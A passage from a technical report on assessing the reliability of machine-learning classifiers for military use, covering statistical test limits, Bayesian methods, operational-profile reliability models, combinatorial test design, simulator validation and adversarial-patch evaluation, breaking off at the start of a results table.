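If a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure must be about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

Developers could instead try to extrapolate with *reliability growth models*, which use the times between past failures to predict how reliable a program will be after the next fix. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 98% to less than 0.1% as its developers removed bugs. They calculated that even if the trend continued perfectly, testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last bug they had to remove.

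The problem begins well below these extremes. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated average time to failure. By the 130th failure, that average had improved by a factor of 3.6, but the total testing time had grown to 70 times the new average. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less.

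Littlewood and Strigini derived the probability that a system that has run for *t₀* hours without failing will run for another *t* hours without failing. If the failure rate is constant and the observer starts with no useful knowledge, that probability is *t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour mission, but only an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. The observer would have to see a billion hours without failure to give the system an even chance of lasting a billion more.

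Redundancy does not get around the limit, because its benefit depends on errors being independent. Suppose three programs vote once a second and each is wrong once in a million votes. If their errors are independent, the probability that a majority will be wrong is only about one in 100 million per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that it could be as high as about 1% if the errors are not independent. Testers cannot establish independence at that level without an impossibly long test. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Three neural networks trained on the same images are likely to fail together too, because any vehicle missing from the images is missing from the training of all three.

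Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 1.3. An image classifier can process thousands of stored images in minutes, but somebody also has to decide whether each answer is correct, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than producing the answer. Showing a failure rate below one in a million takes nearly three million images without an error. At ten seconds per image, checking the labels would take one person about four years of full-time work. If that person makes one mistake per thousand images, those mistakes will far outnumber the classifier errors the test is meant to detect.

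For these reasons, the limit is at least as tight for learned components as for other software. Aviation regulators concluded that no available method of quantifying errors in conventional software deserved enough confidence, so they rely on good development practice instead. Much of that practice does not carry over to neural networks. Dong, Huang and colleagues, including two Dstl researchers, argue in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) that machine learning explicitly requires probabilistic claims. They state theirs as the probability of misclassification per random input. Learned components therefore rely more heavily on statistical testing, which cannot demonstrate very high reliability.

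Many military uses do not need tests to demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini say that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because simpler and safer designs may offer less protection from an enemy. They also suggest designing the wider system so that it does not need ultra-reliable software. British nuclear guidance of the time took this approach. It forbade any claim better than one failure per 10,000 demands for safety-critical software and left any further risk reduction to separate safety mechanisms. Demonstrating even that rate at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. For the imagined classifier, the equivalent would be to require a second sensor or a person to confirm the label "armoured vehicle" before anyone acts on it. This helps only to the extent that the second check does not fail on the same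 smoky images.

### Using earlier evidence

*Bayesian* methods use what testers knew before the test, which the zero-failure rule ignores. The analyst describes existing knowledge of the reliability as a probability distribution, the *prior*, and multiplies it by the probability of the test results at each possible reliability. The product, once rescaled, is the *posterior*, which describes what the analyst should now believe. It allows statements such as "there is a 95% probability that the reliability is above 99%", which many people wrongly take an ordinary confidence level to mean. Sieck and Kolsti (2023), in *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation*, make the case for these methods to Pentagon decision-makers, but acknowledge that defence testers still more commonly use the ordinary, "frequentist" approach.

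For pass/fail tests, the usual prior works as though the analyst had already run some trials. Suppose the requirement is a 95% probability that reliability is at least 99%, and an earlier version of the classifier has already been through 200 trials. The number of new trials without a failure is then:

| Earlier evidence | New trials needed |
|---|---|
| None; every reliability equally likely | 298 |
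| 200 correct out of 200, counted at half weight | 198 |
| 200 correct out of 200, counted in full | 98 |
| 199 correct out of 200, counted in full | 272 |

Old trials can greatly reduce the number of new tests needed, but the reduction depends on a judgement about how relevant those trials are, and a single failure among them removes most of it.

*Bayesian Reliability* (Wilson and Fronczyk, 2016), published by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the Pentagon, distinguishes a *demonstration test*, which relies only on its own data, from an *assurance test*, which uses other evidence to reduce the number of trials. Its example uses invented data for a guided bomb that failed in two of 14 drops. A prior that treats all reliabilities as equally likely gives an estimate of 0.81, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.60 and 0.96. Adding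 an earlier test with three failures in 17 drops, counted as only seven because its conditions were not fully realistic, raises the estimate to 0.85 and narrows the range to 0.67–0.96. If the earlier record is instead a poor one, with nine failures in 17 drops counted as three, the estimate is 0.78 and the range 0.57–0.94.

Part of the difference seems to arise because Wilson and Fronczyk's published figures appear to leave out the one success and one failure that their formula adds to every prior. The formula as printed gives 0.82 and 0.76 for the last two cases. With only 14 drops, omitting one success and one failure changes the answer by a few hundredths, about as much as the earlier evidence does.

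Many people object that the choice of prior is arbitrary and subjective. This is a serious problem in a procurement dispute, because a supplier and a customer who choose different priors could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. Wilson and Fronczyk reply that a prior has to be defensible and relevant, and that analysts should repeat the calculation with other reasonable priors to see whether the conclusion holds. They also warn against giving any reliability value a prior probability of zero, because its probability will then stay at zero whatever the test shows.

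A prior that looks neutral for each component may be pessimistic about the whole system. For example, a drone may need three working components to detect a vehicle, label it and transmit the result. If an analyst treats every reliability as equally likely for each component, the drone's average prior reliability is only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, even though no test has shown that it performs badly.

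IDA's work on the Stryker, a family of US Army armoured vehicles, is a good example of how to justify combining evidence. In *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues begin by noting that reliability requirements are difficult to verify in a single test when budgets are shrinking. IDA's *Improving Reliability Estimates* justifies pooling data from the different vehicles largely by their common chassis. IDA (2013) describes hierarchical models, which treat the vehicles as similar but not identical and use the data to estimate how much weight each variant and test phase should get. *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation* applies several methods to the Stryker and measures how much each assumption changes the result, a check that sceptical customers should ask for.

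It is less clear what the equivalent of a common chassis would be for neural networks. Two versions of a classifier may share their design and nearly all their training images, but until testers have compared the versions' outputs image by image, they have little reason to give the old version's test record much weight in judging the new one.

Priors do not remove the limit on very high reliability either. Littlewood and Strigini, who prefer Bayesian methods, considered an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure but can test it for only 1,000. The observer essentially has to believe this before the test begins. A good development record is not enough to justify that belief. If a method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the probability that it will succeed in the next is 11/12, or about 92%.

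### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few engineers can honestly describe their knowledge as a complete probability distribution, but they may be willing to make a more limited claim, such as "I am 90% sure that this classifier is at least 99.9% reliable". *Conservative Bayesian inference* starts from a partial statement like this, considers every prior consistent with it, and reports the least favourable result.

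Suppose the requirement is 99% and the test produces no failures. In the worst prior that fits the engineer's statement, the classifier is either exactly 99.9% reliable, with probability θ, or just under 99% reliable, with probability 1 − θ. The first value is the least impressive one that satisfies the statement, and the second is the unacceptable one that is hardest to detect. After *n* successes, the probability that the classifier meets the requirement is at least

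θ × 0.999*ⁿ* / (θ × 0.999*ⁿ* + (1 − θ) × 0.99*ⁿ*)

To raise this to 95%, an engineer who was 90% sure beforehand needs 83 trials, and one who was 80% sure needs 173. One who was only 50% sure needs 326, more than the 299 required by the zero-failure rule. The two results don't conflict, because the methods support different kinds of claim, but the comparison shows that weak prior evidence may not reduce the number of trials needed when an analyst treats it with full caution.

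This approach partly answers the objection about arbitrary priors, because the engineer has to defend one number instead of a whole curve. Critics can fairly say that nobody believes the worst-case prior, which puts all its probability on two values, and that using it may waste good evidence. The approach also breaks down if the test produces even one failure. The engineer's statement does not exclude a perfect classifier, so the worst-case prior is then one that places the whole 90% on perfection. The failure rules out perfection, and the guaranteed probability drops to zero. To get a useful answer, the engineer has to add another belief, such as a limit on how good the classifier could plausibly be.

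The 90% still needs a source. Dong and colleagues note that earlier work, including some of their own, combined prior knowledge with operating data without discussing where to get that knowledge. They propose deriving it from an estimate of which inputs will occur in use and tests of how often small changes to those inputs make the classifier wrong. This replaces an opinion with measurements, but the measurements are also uncertain, and an engineer who counts the same images again as new trials would use the evidence twice.

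## Do test-set results hold in the conditions of use?

Suppose developers retrain the imagined drone-video classifier, and the new version labels 98% of vehicles correctly by day, 90% at dusk and 60% through smoke. Of the 1,000 images in their test set, 80% show daylight, 15% dusk and 5% smoke, which gives an overall accuracy of 94.9%. For a unit that meets 40% of its vehicles by day, 30% at dusk and 30% through smoke, the same weighting gives only

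0.40 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 84.2%

The unit sees about 16 mistakes per hundred vehicles instead of five.

### Reliability under an operational profile

The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions a system will meet in use. The unit's 40/30/30 mix is a very simple example. A classifier's reliability depends on the operational profile, so the same software can be more reliable in one unit than in another.

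The idea that some software faults cause failures far more often than others is older than machine learning. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

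The profile also affects what developers should fix. Eliminating every daylight error would raise the drone classifier's test accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while halving its errors in smoke would raise it by 1.0. In the unit's conditions of use, the gains would be 0.8 and 6.0 points, so developers who followed the test score would fix the daylight errors when reducing the smoke errors would help the unit more. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* about searches for misleading images, which can use up a test budget on errors that users rarely meet.

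Testers can recalculate accuracy for a new profile without running the classifier again, but the new estimate is less certain because it relies more heavily on the 50 smoke images. Its standard error rises from about 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. If a tenth of the unit's vehicles appear in snow, the calculation can only place accuracy between 76% and 86%, because the test set contains no snow images and weighting can't make up for them.

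### Dividing the inputs into cells

Three conditions are too coarse for a serious assessment. "Smoke" covers thin haze and thick cloud, and the classifier may do well in one and badly in the other. University researchers, mostly at Liverpool, worked with Alec Banks and Victoria Cox of Dstl on a *reliability assessment model* that applies the same weighting to very small regions of the input space, called cells. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version. Dong and colleagues extended it to larger images and robots.

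The method estimates λ, the probability that the classifier mislabels the next input from the profile:

λ = ∫ *I*(*x*) *Op*(*x*) d*x*

Here *I*(*x*) is 1 if the classifier mislabels input *x* and 0 if it does not, and *Op*(*x*) is the profile's probability density at *x*. Dividing the inputs into *m* cells turns the integral into a weighted sum:

λ = *p*₁λ₁ + *p*₂λ₂ + … + *pₘ*λ*ₘ*

The next input falls in cell *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and the classifier then mislabels it with probability λ*ᵢ*. Summing *pᵢ*λ*ᵢ* over three cells, one each for day, dusk and smoke, gives the unit's error rate of 15.8%.

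Every input in a cell must have the same correct label, so the researchers measure how close together inputs with different labels come and make the cells smaller than that distance. In their main example, a challenge from Siemens Mobility, the inputs are points on a unit square, and their labels could stand for red and green traffic lights. The measured distance is 0.004013, so the researchers divide the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004.

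*Estimating the profile.* Kernel density estimation places a small hump, *K*, over each of the *n* recorded inputs *Xⱼ* and adds up the humps. In one dimension, with *h* setting their width, the formula is

*Op*(*x*) ≈ (1/*nh*) × (sum of *K*((*x* − *Xⱼ*)/*h*) over all recorded inputs *j*)

For a small cell on the square, *pᵢ* is roughly the cell's area times the density at its centre. The researchers measure the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, refitting the curve and seeing how much the answer varies. This step needs no labels, so raw drone footage would be enough.

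*Estimating errors within a cell.* If a cell contains labelled data, the researchers apply that label to the whole cell. If the labels conflict, they set λ*ᵢ* to 1, the most cautious value. If the cell is empty, they run the classifier on random points in it and treat its most common answer as correct. They then draw more points uniformly at random and estimate λ*ᵢ* as the share that the classifier gets wrong. Twenty errors in 1,000 points would give a λ*ᵢ* of 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.004. A low λ*ᵢ* is evidence that the classifier reliably gives the correct label, which is a stricter test than consistency because a classifier that labels everything a dog is consistent but useless.

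*Combining the cells.* The estimate of λ is the sum of the estimated *pᵢ*λ*ᵢ*. Its variance is the sum, over all cells, of

λ*ᵢ*² Var(*pᵢ*) + *pᵢ*² Var(λ*ᵢ*) + Var(*pᵢ*) Var(λ*ᵢ*)

and an upper bound is

λ + *z* √Var(λ)

where *z* is 1.96 for 97.5% confidence. Suppose the drone unit is unsure only about smoke, with a standard error of 0.05 on both its share of use and its error rate. The standard error of λ is then 0.025, and the upper bound is 20.7%.

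The variance formula treats all the estimates as independent. They can't be entirely independent, because the shares must add up to one, so a larger share for smoke means a smaller share for something else. Shared mistakes are more worrying, because if labellers confused the same two vehicles throughout the data, many cells would be wrong together and the formula would understate the uncertainty. Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify in practice and say they assume it largely to keep the mathematics tractable.

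### From points to images

One of their underwater images has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each. Splitting each value into just two ranges would produce 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells, a number with more than 59,000 digits. They therefore train a variational auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, here eight or 16, and reconstructs an approximation from it. They estimate the profile in this smaller space, turn the points back into images, and build a cell around each image by letting every pixel vary up to a fixed limit. They test a random selection of *k* cells and calculate

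λ ≈ (sum of *pᵢ*λ*ᵢ*) / (sum of *pᵢ*)

The variance now reflects only which cells they happened to select. It leaves out the uncertainty in each *pᵢ* and λ*ᵢ*, which they assume is negligible.

Errors may be so rare within a cell that ordinary sampling would miss them. *Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The computer keeps the 10% of variations that come closest to causing an error, generates more that are at least as close, and repeats. In six stages, it can reach a one-in-a-million event with thousands of samples instead of millions.

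### What the experiments found

Besides the Siemens points, the researchers used two artificial sets of points and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They trained each image classifier normally and then again by *adversarial training*, which uses images altered to mislead the network.

| Classifier | Ordinary test error | Estimated λ |
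|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial points | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial points | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST, normal training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, test error and λ favour different classifiers. The normally trained classifier has about half the test error of the other but three times the λ. The better choice for a customer depends on whether the disturbances inside the cells resemble those that will affect a camera in use.

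The MNIST estimates are harder to believe. If the test images represent use, as the method assumes of its data, the test error is a direct estimate of λ, and 10,000 images make it accurate to about 0.3 percentage points. An estimate 50 times lower is inconsistent with it. Dong and colleagues attribute the low MNIST figures to a very uneven profile. Another possible cause is that the image version counts frequency twice. The cells come from recorded data, so common kinds of image already supply more of them, and each of those cells then also receives a higher weight. For example, if 90% of inputs have an error rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of 20%, the true λ is 2.9%, but counting frequency twice would give about 1.2%.

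λ also depends heavily on how researchers draw and select the cells. For classifiers with almost the same test errors, the first version of the method gave a λ of 3.7% on MNIST and 23.4% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST figure fell by a factor of 77 between versions. λ is therefore of little use for comparing suppliers unless they all use the same settings.

For the sparse artificial points, λ is only about a tenth of the test error. The researchers attribute the general gap on point data to robust classifiers, but empty cells may contribute. If a classifier mislabels every point in an empty cell, its majority answer becomes the "correct" label and the method counts no errors there. The researchers acknowledge that their assumption about empty cells is strong when a classifier performs very poorly in some regions.

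The published upper bounds for the point data also look too low. They equal the mean plus 1.96 times the listed variance, but the formula uses the square root of the variance. Unless the column lists standard deviations, the bound for the Siemens points should be about 0.88%, not 0.49%.

The robot studies used YOLOv3, a network that finds and labels objects in images. In a simulated water tank, an underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Adversarial training lowered the detector's mean average precision, a summary of precision and recall, from 0.92 to 0.85 on test images, but it also lowered λ. A real ground vehicle had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its mean average precision from 0.99 to 0.80 overall, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training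 can harm reliability when it lowers accuracy this much. They published λ for both vehicles only as graphs, and they removed images with more than one type of object from the underwater study.

They also applied the method to a hospital decision tool with 11 inputs, where its estimate agreed with one from 100,000 plain random samples. This comparison is a useful check on the sampling, but not on the profile or the labels. None of the studies compared λ with failures counted in later operation.

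### From λ to a safety argument

An error rate is useful to a safety engineer only if there is a limit to compare it with. To set that limit, Dong and colleagues begin with a hazard and operability study, in which a team applies prompts such as "too late" or "wrong value" to each flow of data in the vehicle. For example, a wrong value from the object detector could lead to erratic steering and then a collision with a pipeline. A *fault tree* connects these chains of events with "and" and "or" gates. Engineers can use it to calculate the probability of an accident from the probabilities of component failures, or to work backwards from a target accident probability to limits on those failures.

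Suppose, with invented figures, that an underwater vehicle may come too close to a pipeline at most once in 1,000 approaches. A misclassification causes this only if a sonar alarm also fails, which happens 2% of the time, and all other faults together contribute 0.0002. Then

0.02λ + 0.0002 ≤ 0.001

so λ can be at most 4%, provided that the alarm fails independently of the classifier. The 1-in-1,000 target has to come from somewhere too. The researchers suggest the record of human divers and remote operators, but warn that data on their performance may be lacking.

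The component-level claim is then that the upper bound on λ is below the limit. It rests on the four steps of the method, and each assumption becomes a side-claim that needs its own evidence. An assessor judges whether that evidence is enough. The argument covers only the classification of an object when it first comes into view. Locating the object, detecting it in time and tracking it would need separate measures. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a review by a co-author of the method, stresses that safety is a property of the whole system and that how to carry robustness evidence rigorously into system-level claims is still an open research question.

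### Can anyone estimate the profile?

Developers usually collect similar numbers of examples of each class so that a classifier learns them all. This makes training data a poor guide to the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. Dong and colleagues suggest building a separate dataset from earlier products, simulation and expert judgement, and updating the profile during operation. That is more practical for a survey robot than for an army preparing to fight somewhere new. An opponent may also change the profile deliberately, for instance by making smoke. Zhao cautions that attackers who adapt to defences need not follow any profile that testers sampled, so a claim about security needs separate adversarial tests.

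More recent work treats the profile as uncertain. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses ranges of probabilities instead of single values. *More Agents, More Reliable?*, a 2026 paper on systems of several language models, calculates such ranges from a usage log with the *imprecise Dirichlet model*. In effect, the model adds a few imaginary observations to the log, which could fall under any condition. If a drone unit has logged ten vehicles, three of them in smoke, and the analyst adds two imaginary ones, the estimated share of smoke is between 3/12 and 5/12. If day and dusk keep their original ratio, the classifier's expected accuracy is between 80% and 86%. After 100 vehicles, 30 of them in smoke, both ends of the accuracy range round to 84%.

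### Does every cell have one correct label?

The assumption that each cell contains only one class comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which measured the distance between images with different labels in four datasets. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest distance in the training data was 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10, so cells that let each pixel vary by 0.3 and 0.1 respectively should not contain two classes.

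Although these collections are much cleaner than battlefield video, one of them contained a duplicated image with conflicting labels. Yang and colleagues note that measurements on a sample do not prove that the classes are separate everywhere. The smallest distance in a sample can only shrink as more images are added, so cells based on it tend to be too large. Dong and colleagues recommend monitoring this distance and redrawing the cells when it changes significantly.

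In thick smoke, a truck and an armoured vehicle may produce practically the same image, and no cell size will separate them. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) shows that requiring one label for all neighbouring inputs makes some error unavoidable where the true classes meet. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) examines the corresponding limit for measures that, like λ*ᵢ*, allow a small share of errors. In 2026, Zhao takes a more cautious view than the original assumption and holds that a small distance between two inputs does not by itself establish that they have the same acceptable answer.

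### What happens inside a cell

The method assumes that all variations within a cell are equally likely, which amounts to random noise in every pixel. Smoke, blur and fading light change many pixels together and may cause errors that random noise almost never causes. Deliberate attacks depart furthest from this assumption. The estimated λ for the normally trained MNIST classifier was below 0.05%, yet an attack program called DeepFool caused errors with an average change of only 0.198, well within the cells' limit of 0.3.

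Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, drop the fixed noise distribution because using a badly chosen one may underestimate the risk. They instead search a set of possible distributions for an unfavourable one and report a more cautious figure. How cautious the figure is depends on the set. If the set includes distributions that put all their probability on a single image, one adversarial example in a cell makes that cell's λ*ᵢ* equal to 1, and the measure becomes a worst-case test. Someone still has to decide which disturbances are plausible for a given camera and theatre.

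### Coverage and cost

Computing time is manageable. Testing 25,000 CIFAR-10 cells takes about two days on one machine at the reported 6.74 seconds per cell. Coverage is the bigger problem, because the cells come from recorded data and so leave out any condition that nobody recorded.

Zhao and colleagues proposed testing the most common cells until they account for, say, 99% of expected use, and then assuming that the classifier fails on every input in the remaining cells. This assumption is cautious, but it adds one percentage point to λ, so the method could not support a claim of better than 99% reliability at that setting. Assuming that the untested cells resemble the tested ones would allow stronger claims, but without evidence about the rare conditions in which a military classifier may be most likely to fail.

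Researchers can now better compare the tools for measuring robustness within cells. Zhao's 2025 review found no standard benchmark for probabilistic robustness, and *PRBench* (2025) has since introduced one. Validating a complete reliability estimate is harder. Zhao proposes predicting failure rates and checking them against later operation, but says the framework as a whole has not yet been tested this way.

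## How are tests chosen across weather, terrain, sensors and deception?

Testers have to fill the gaps in recorded data by choosing conditions on purpose, and there are always more combinations than they can fly.

Suppose the testers of the imagined drone-video classifier vary five factors with three levels each: light (noon, overcast, dusk), air (clear, haze, smoke), ground (road, field, woodland), camera lens (clean, wet, dusty) and camouflage (none, branches, net). That makes 3⁵, or 243, combinations. Flying all of them at two a day would take four months, and longer if the testers have to wait for the right weather. A sixth factor with three levels would triple the number of combinations to 729.

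### Covering every pair

*Combinatorial testing* starts from the idea that most failures need only one factor, or two acting together. Testers therefore make sure that every pair of levels occurs in at least one test. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 90 combinations to cover. One test covers ten of them at once, and these 11 tests cover all 90:

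| Test | Light | Air | Ground | Lens | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noon | Clear | Road | Clean | None |
| 2 | Noon | Haze | Field | Dusty | Branches |
| 3 | Overcast | Clear | Field | Wet | Net |
| 4 | Dusk | Haze | Road | Wet | Branches |
| 5 | Overcast | Smoke | Field | Clean | Branches |
| 6 | Overcast | Haze | Woodland | Wet | None |
| 7 | Noon | Smoke | Woodland | Wet | Net |
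| 8 | Dusk | Clear | Woodland | Dusty | Branches |
| 9 | Overcast | Smoke | Road | Dusty | Net |
| 10 | Dusk | Haze | Woodland | Clean | Net |
| 11 | Dusk | Smoke | Field | Dusty | None |

For example, smoke is combined with a clean lens in test 5, a wet lens in test 7 and a dusty lens in tests 9 and 11. Adding a sixth factor would require only one more test.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that occur only when three factors combine. If the classifier fails only on vehicles under a net, at dusk, in smoke, the tests in the table would miss the failure because they include each pair of these conditions but never all three together. The 11 tests cover 110 of the 270 possible triples, and covering every triple would take at least 27 tests.

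A pair of conditions also counts as covered after a test with a single vehicle. If the classifier mislabels 20% of vehicles seen through haze and a dusty lens, a test with one vehicle has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Getting that chance below 5% takes 14 independent vehicles per test, or 154 across the 11 tests. Even full coverage leaves out any factor the testers didn't list, such as sunlight glinting off wet roads.

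The same count works on existing images. If the training images contain 72 of the 90 pairs, their coverage is 80%, and the 18 missing pairs are the ones to film next. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used combinatorial coverage on handwritten digits to select test sets that strain a model, training sets that make it more robust, and data for adapting it to new surroundings. The method does not need access to the model, which helps when a contractor owns it. However, drone video is very different from handwritten digits, and somebody would first have to label every image with its light, air and ground.

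### Measuring how factors combine

A pairwise test set can show that a system fails, but it's poor at showing why. In the table, haze and a dusty lens occur together only in test 2, where the vehicle also stands in a field under branches. Bad results in that test could come from any of these factors or from a combination of them.

A *designed experiment* varies the factors so that testers can separate their effects. Suppose they film 100 vehicles in each of four conditions, with these invented results:

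| | Clean lens | Dusty lens |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 97% | 90% |
| Haze | 85% | 55% |

Haze alone lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, and dust on the lens alone lowers it by seven. If the two effects added up, accuracy with both would be 78%, but it is 55%. Statisticians call the additional 23-point drop an *interaction*. Its standard error is about seven points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Testers who changed only one factor at a time would have missed it.

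Experiments like this estimate average performance. The Pentagon recommends a separate search for worst cases in learned systems, but that takes many more flight tests than most programmes can carry out.

### Simulation, and why the simulator needs testing too

Simulated tests are cheap to repeat and injure nobody. The Department of Defense quotes a method from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises it. Testers simulate thousands of cases and compare the results statistically with the required standard. They then check in the real world that simulated and real behaviour match in cases spanning the system's range of performance. Simulation can also include situations too dangerous to stage, and threats too numerous or complex to assemble on a test range.

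This method depends on the simulator reproducing the features that affect the network's output. The Department of Defense warns that a real environment may have unknown features that the simulated one lacks. It considers this particularly dangerous for machine learning because a network can be sensitive to features that are irrelevant to people and to traditional algorithms. For example, simulated smoke might look perfect to a pilot but lack the faint grain that a real camera adds in poor light. If the classifier relies on that grain or makes errors because of it, its accuracy in simulation will be misleading, and people will not find the cause by looking at the images.

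A simulator can reproduce a classifier's average accuracy without predicting its failures, so matching averages are not enough to validate the simulator. Suppose testers film 100 scenes on a range, rebuild each one in the simulator, and find that the classifier gets 90 right in both versions. If the classifier fails on the same ten scenes in both, the simulator predicts its failures well. If the two sets of ten failures have no scenes in common, the simulator has predicted none of the real ones.

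Testers also have few real scenes to compare with simulated ones. The available methods for validating a simulator can work with a small sample of live tests. But according to the Department of Defense, they cannot validate it across conditions for which there are no live data and in which behaviour may be highly nonlinear. Testers most want a simulator for those conditions.

This makes real recordings from several sensors valuable. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* describes a five-day trial at Portland Harbour. Dstl and its partners recorded visual, infrared and radar data from ships, ground vehicles and aircraft to develop and validate target-recognition algorithms. The announcement gives no accuracy figures. Five days in one harbour can cover many combinations of sensors and platforms, but only a narrow range of weather.

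Simulating a whole vehicle is harder still. The Department of Defense says that testers risk missing important failure modes unless they run the actual software on its intended operating system and processor. They can do this only if the government has bought the rights to the software. Small errors in the timing of sensor data can also change the simulated behaviour. One possible compromise, which the guidebook takes from Koopman and Wagner (2018), is a series of simulators of increasing detail. Testers use the detailed simulators to check the assumptions of the quick ones, and run live tests alongside both.

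### Searching for the edge of failure

Testers learn little from most simulated flights, because the classifier either succeeds easily or has no chance. The informative flights are those near the boundary between success and failure.

The search is easy when only one factor varies. Suppose the simulator can vary smoke density from 0 to 100, and the classifier labels a truck correctly at 0 and wrongly at 100. The testers try 50. If the label is right, they try 75, and if it's wrong, they try 25. Each test halves the interval that contains the change, so seven tests locate it to within one unit. Testing at even intervals would take about 100 tests to do the same.

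When there are many factors, testers can fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to pick the next scenario, favouring scenarios where the predicted result is close to the pass mark or very uncertain. The Department of Defense describes work of this kind by Mullins and colleagues (2017), who treat the autonomous system as a black box and model only how performance varies with a scenario's set-up. The department adds that such approaches appear relatively complex to implement.

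A search like this can miss failures because it relies on results changing in a fairly orderly way. In the smoke example, the classifier might also fail between densities of 20 and 23, and the halving procedure would probably never test that range. Testers can guard against this by spreading some of their tests widely instead of running them all near the boundary they have found.

Because the search is designed to find failures, its failure rate can't be taken as the failure rate in use. To estimate the rate in use, testers have to weight the results by the operational profile or run a separate random sample.

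### Corrupted images and robustness curves

Testers can also start from real images and make them worse. They add blur, noise or artificial fog in steps, run the classifier on each version, and compare the results with those for the originals. The result is a curve. Here are two imagined classifiers under increasing blur:

| Blur level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 97% | 94% | 86% | 70% | 48% |
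| Classifier B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 82% | 66% |

B has the higher average accuracy over the five levels, 84% against 79% for A. But if 80% of the images in use have no blur, 15% are at level 1 and 5% are at level 2, A's expected accuracy is 96% and B's is about 93%. A customer who needs at least 80% accuracy at level 3 would still have to choose B. Describing both classifiers only as "robust to blur" would omit these differences.

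The Department of Defense notes that some specialists use "robust" to mean insensitive to small changes in input, while others use it to mean acceptable performance in the worst case. A mission needs the whole system to avoid unacceptable performance in all the conditions it will meet, and a model's performance curve is only part of the evidence for that. For example, a drone with a fragile classifier may still do well if it can fly closer when its picture blurs.

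### Testing against deception

Unlike weather, an opponent may deliberately try to present the system with the worst possible image, so testers also use adversarial examples, including printed patches that interfere with an object detector when placed in view. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, has published a taxonomy and definitions for adversarial machine learning that help testers state what kind of attack they tried. Testers also need to state how much the attacker could change and how much the attacker knew about the model, because both can greatly alter the result.

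A common measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. *PAD* (2024) presents a defence that finds and removes patches, and tests it on APRICOT, a public collection of photographs of printed patches. The patches are designed to make a detector report objects that are not there, and with the defence in place they succeeded in 2.27% of cases. That figure depends on choices such as the cut-off for counting a detection, here a score of 0.30.

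The rate also doesn't show whether the detector still finds real objects. A defence that blanked out every picture would score a perfect 0%, because the detector would report no false objects, even though it would also miss every real one. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found a milder version of this problem in *PAD*. The defence did well on digitally altered images, but many others did better on printed patches because PAD tended to mistake people for patches, which spoiled the detector's predictions.

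The same comparison shows why a single rate is not enough. The researchers photographed 30 types of patch at five light levels, at three distances and from a range of angles. The defences' average precision scores were 30–50% lower when the camera was within about 30 degrees of head-on than at other angles, and the defences improved as the light got brighter. The patches, light levels and distances alone make 450 combinations, so the test's 540 frames can't have covered each one from every angle.

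*ARMOR* (2026) tests a training method for detectors that look for cars from the air. The researchers put printed patches on car roofs and recorded the detector's average confidence score for the cars:

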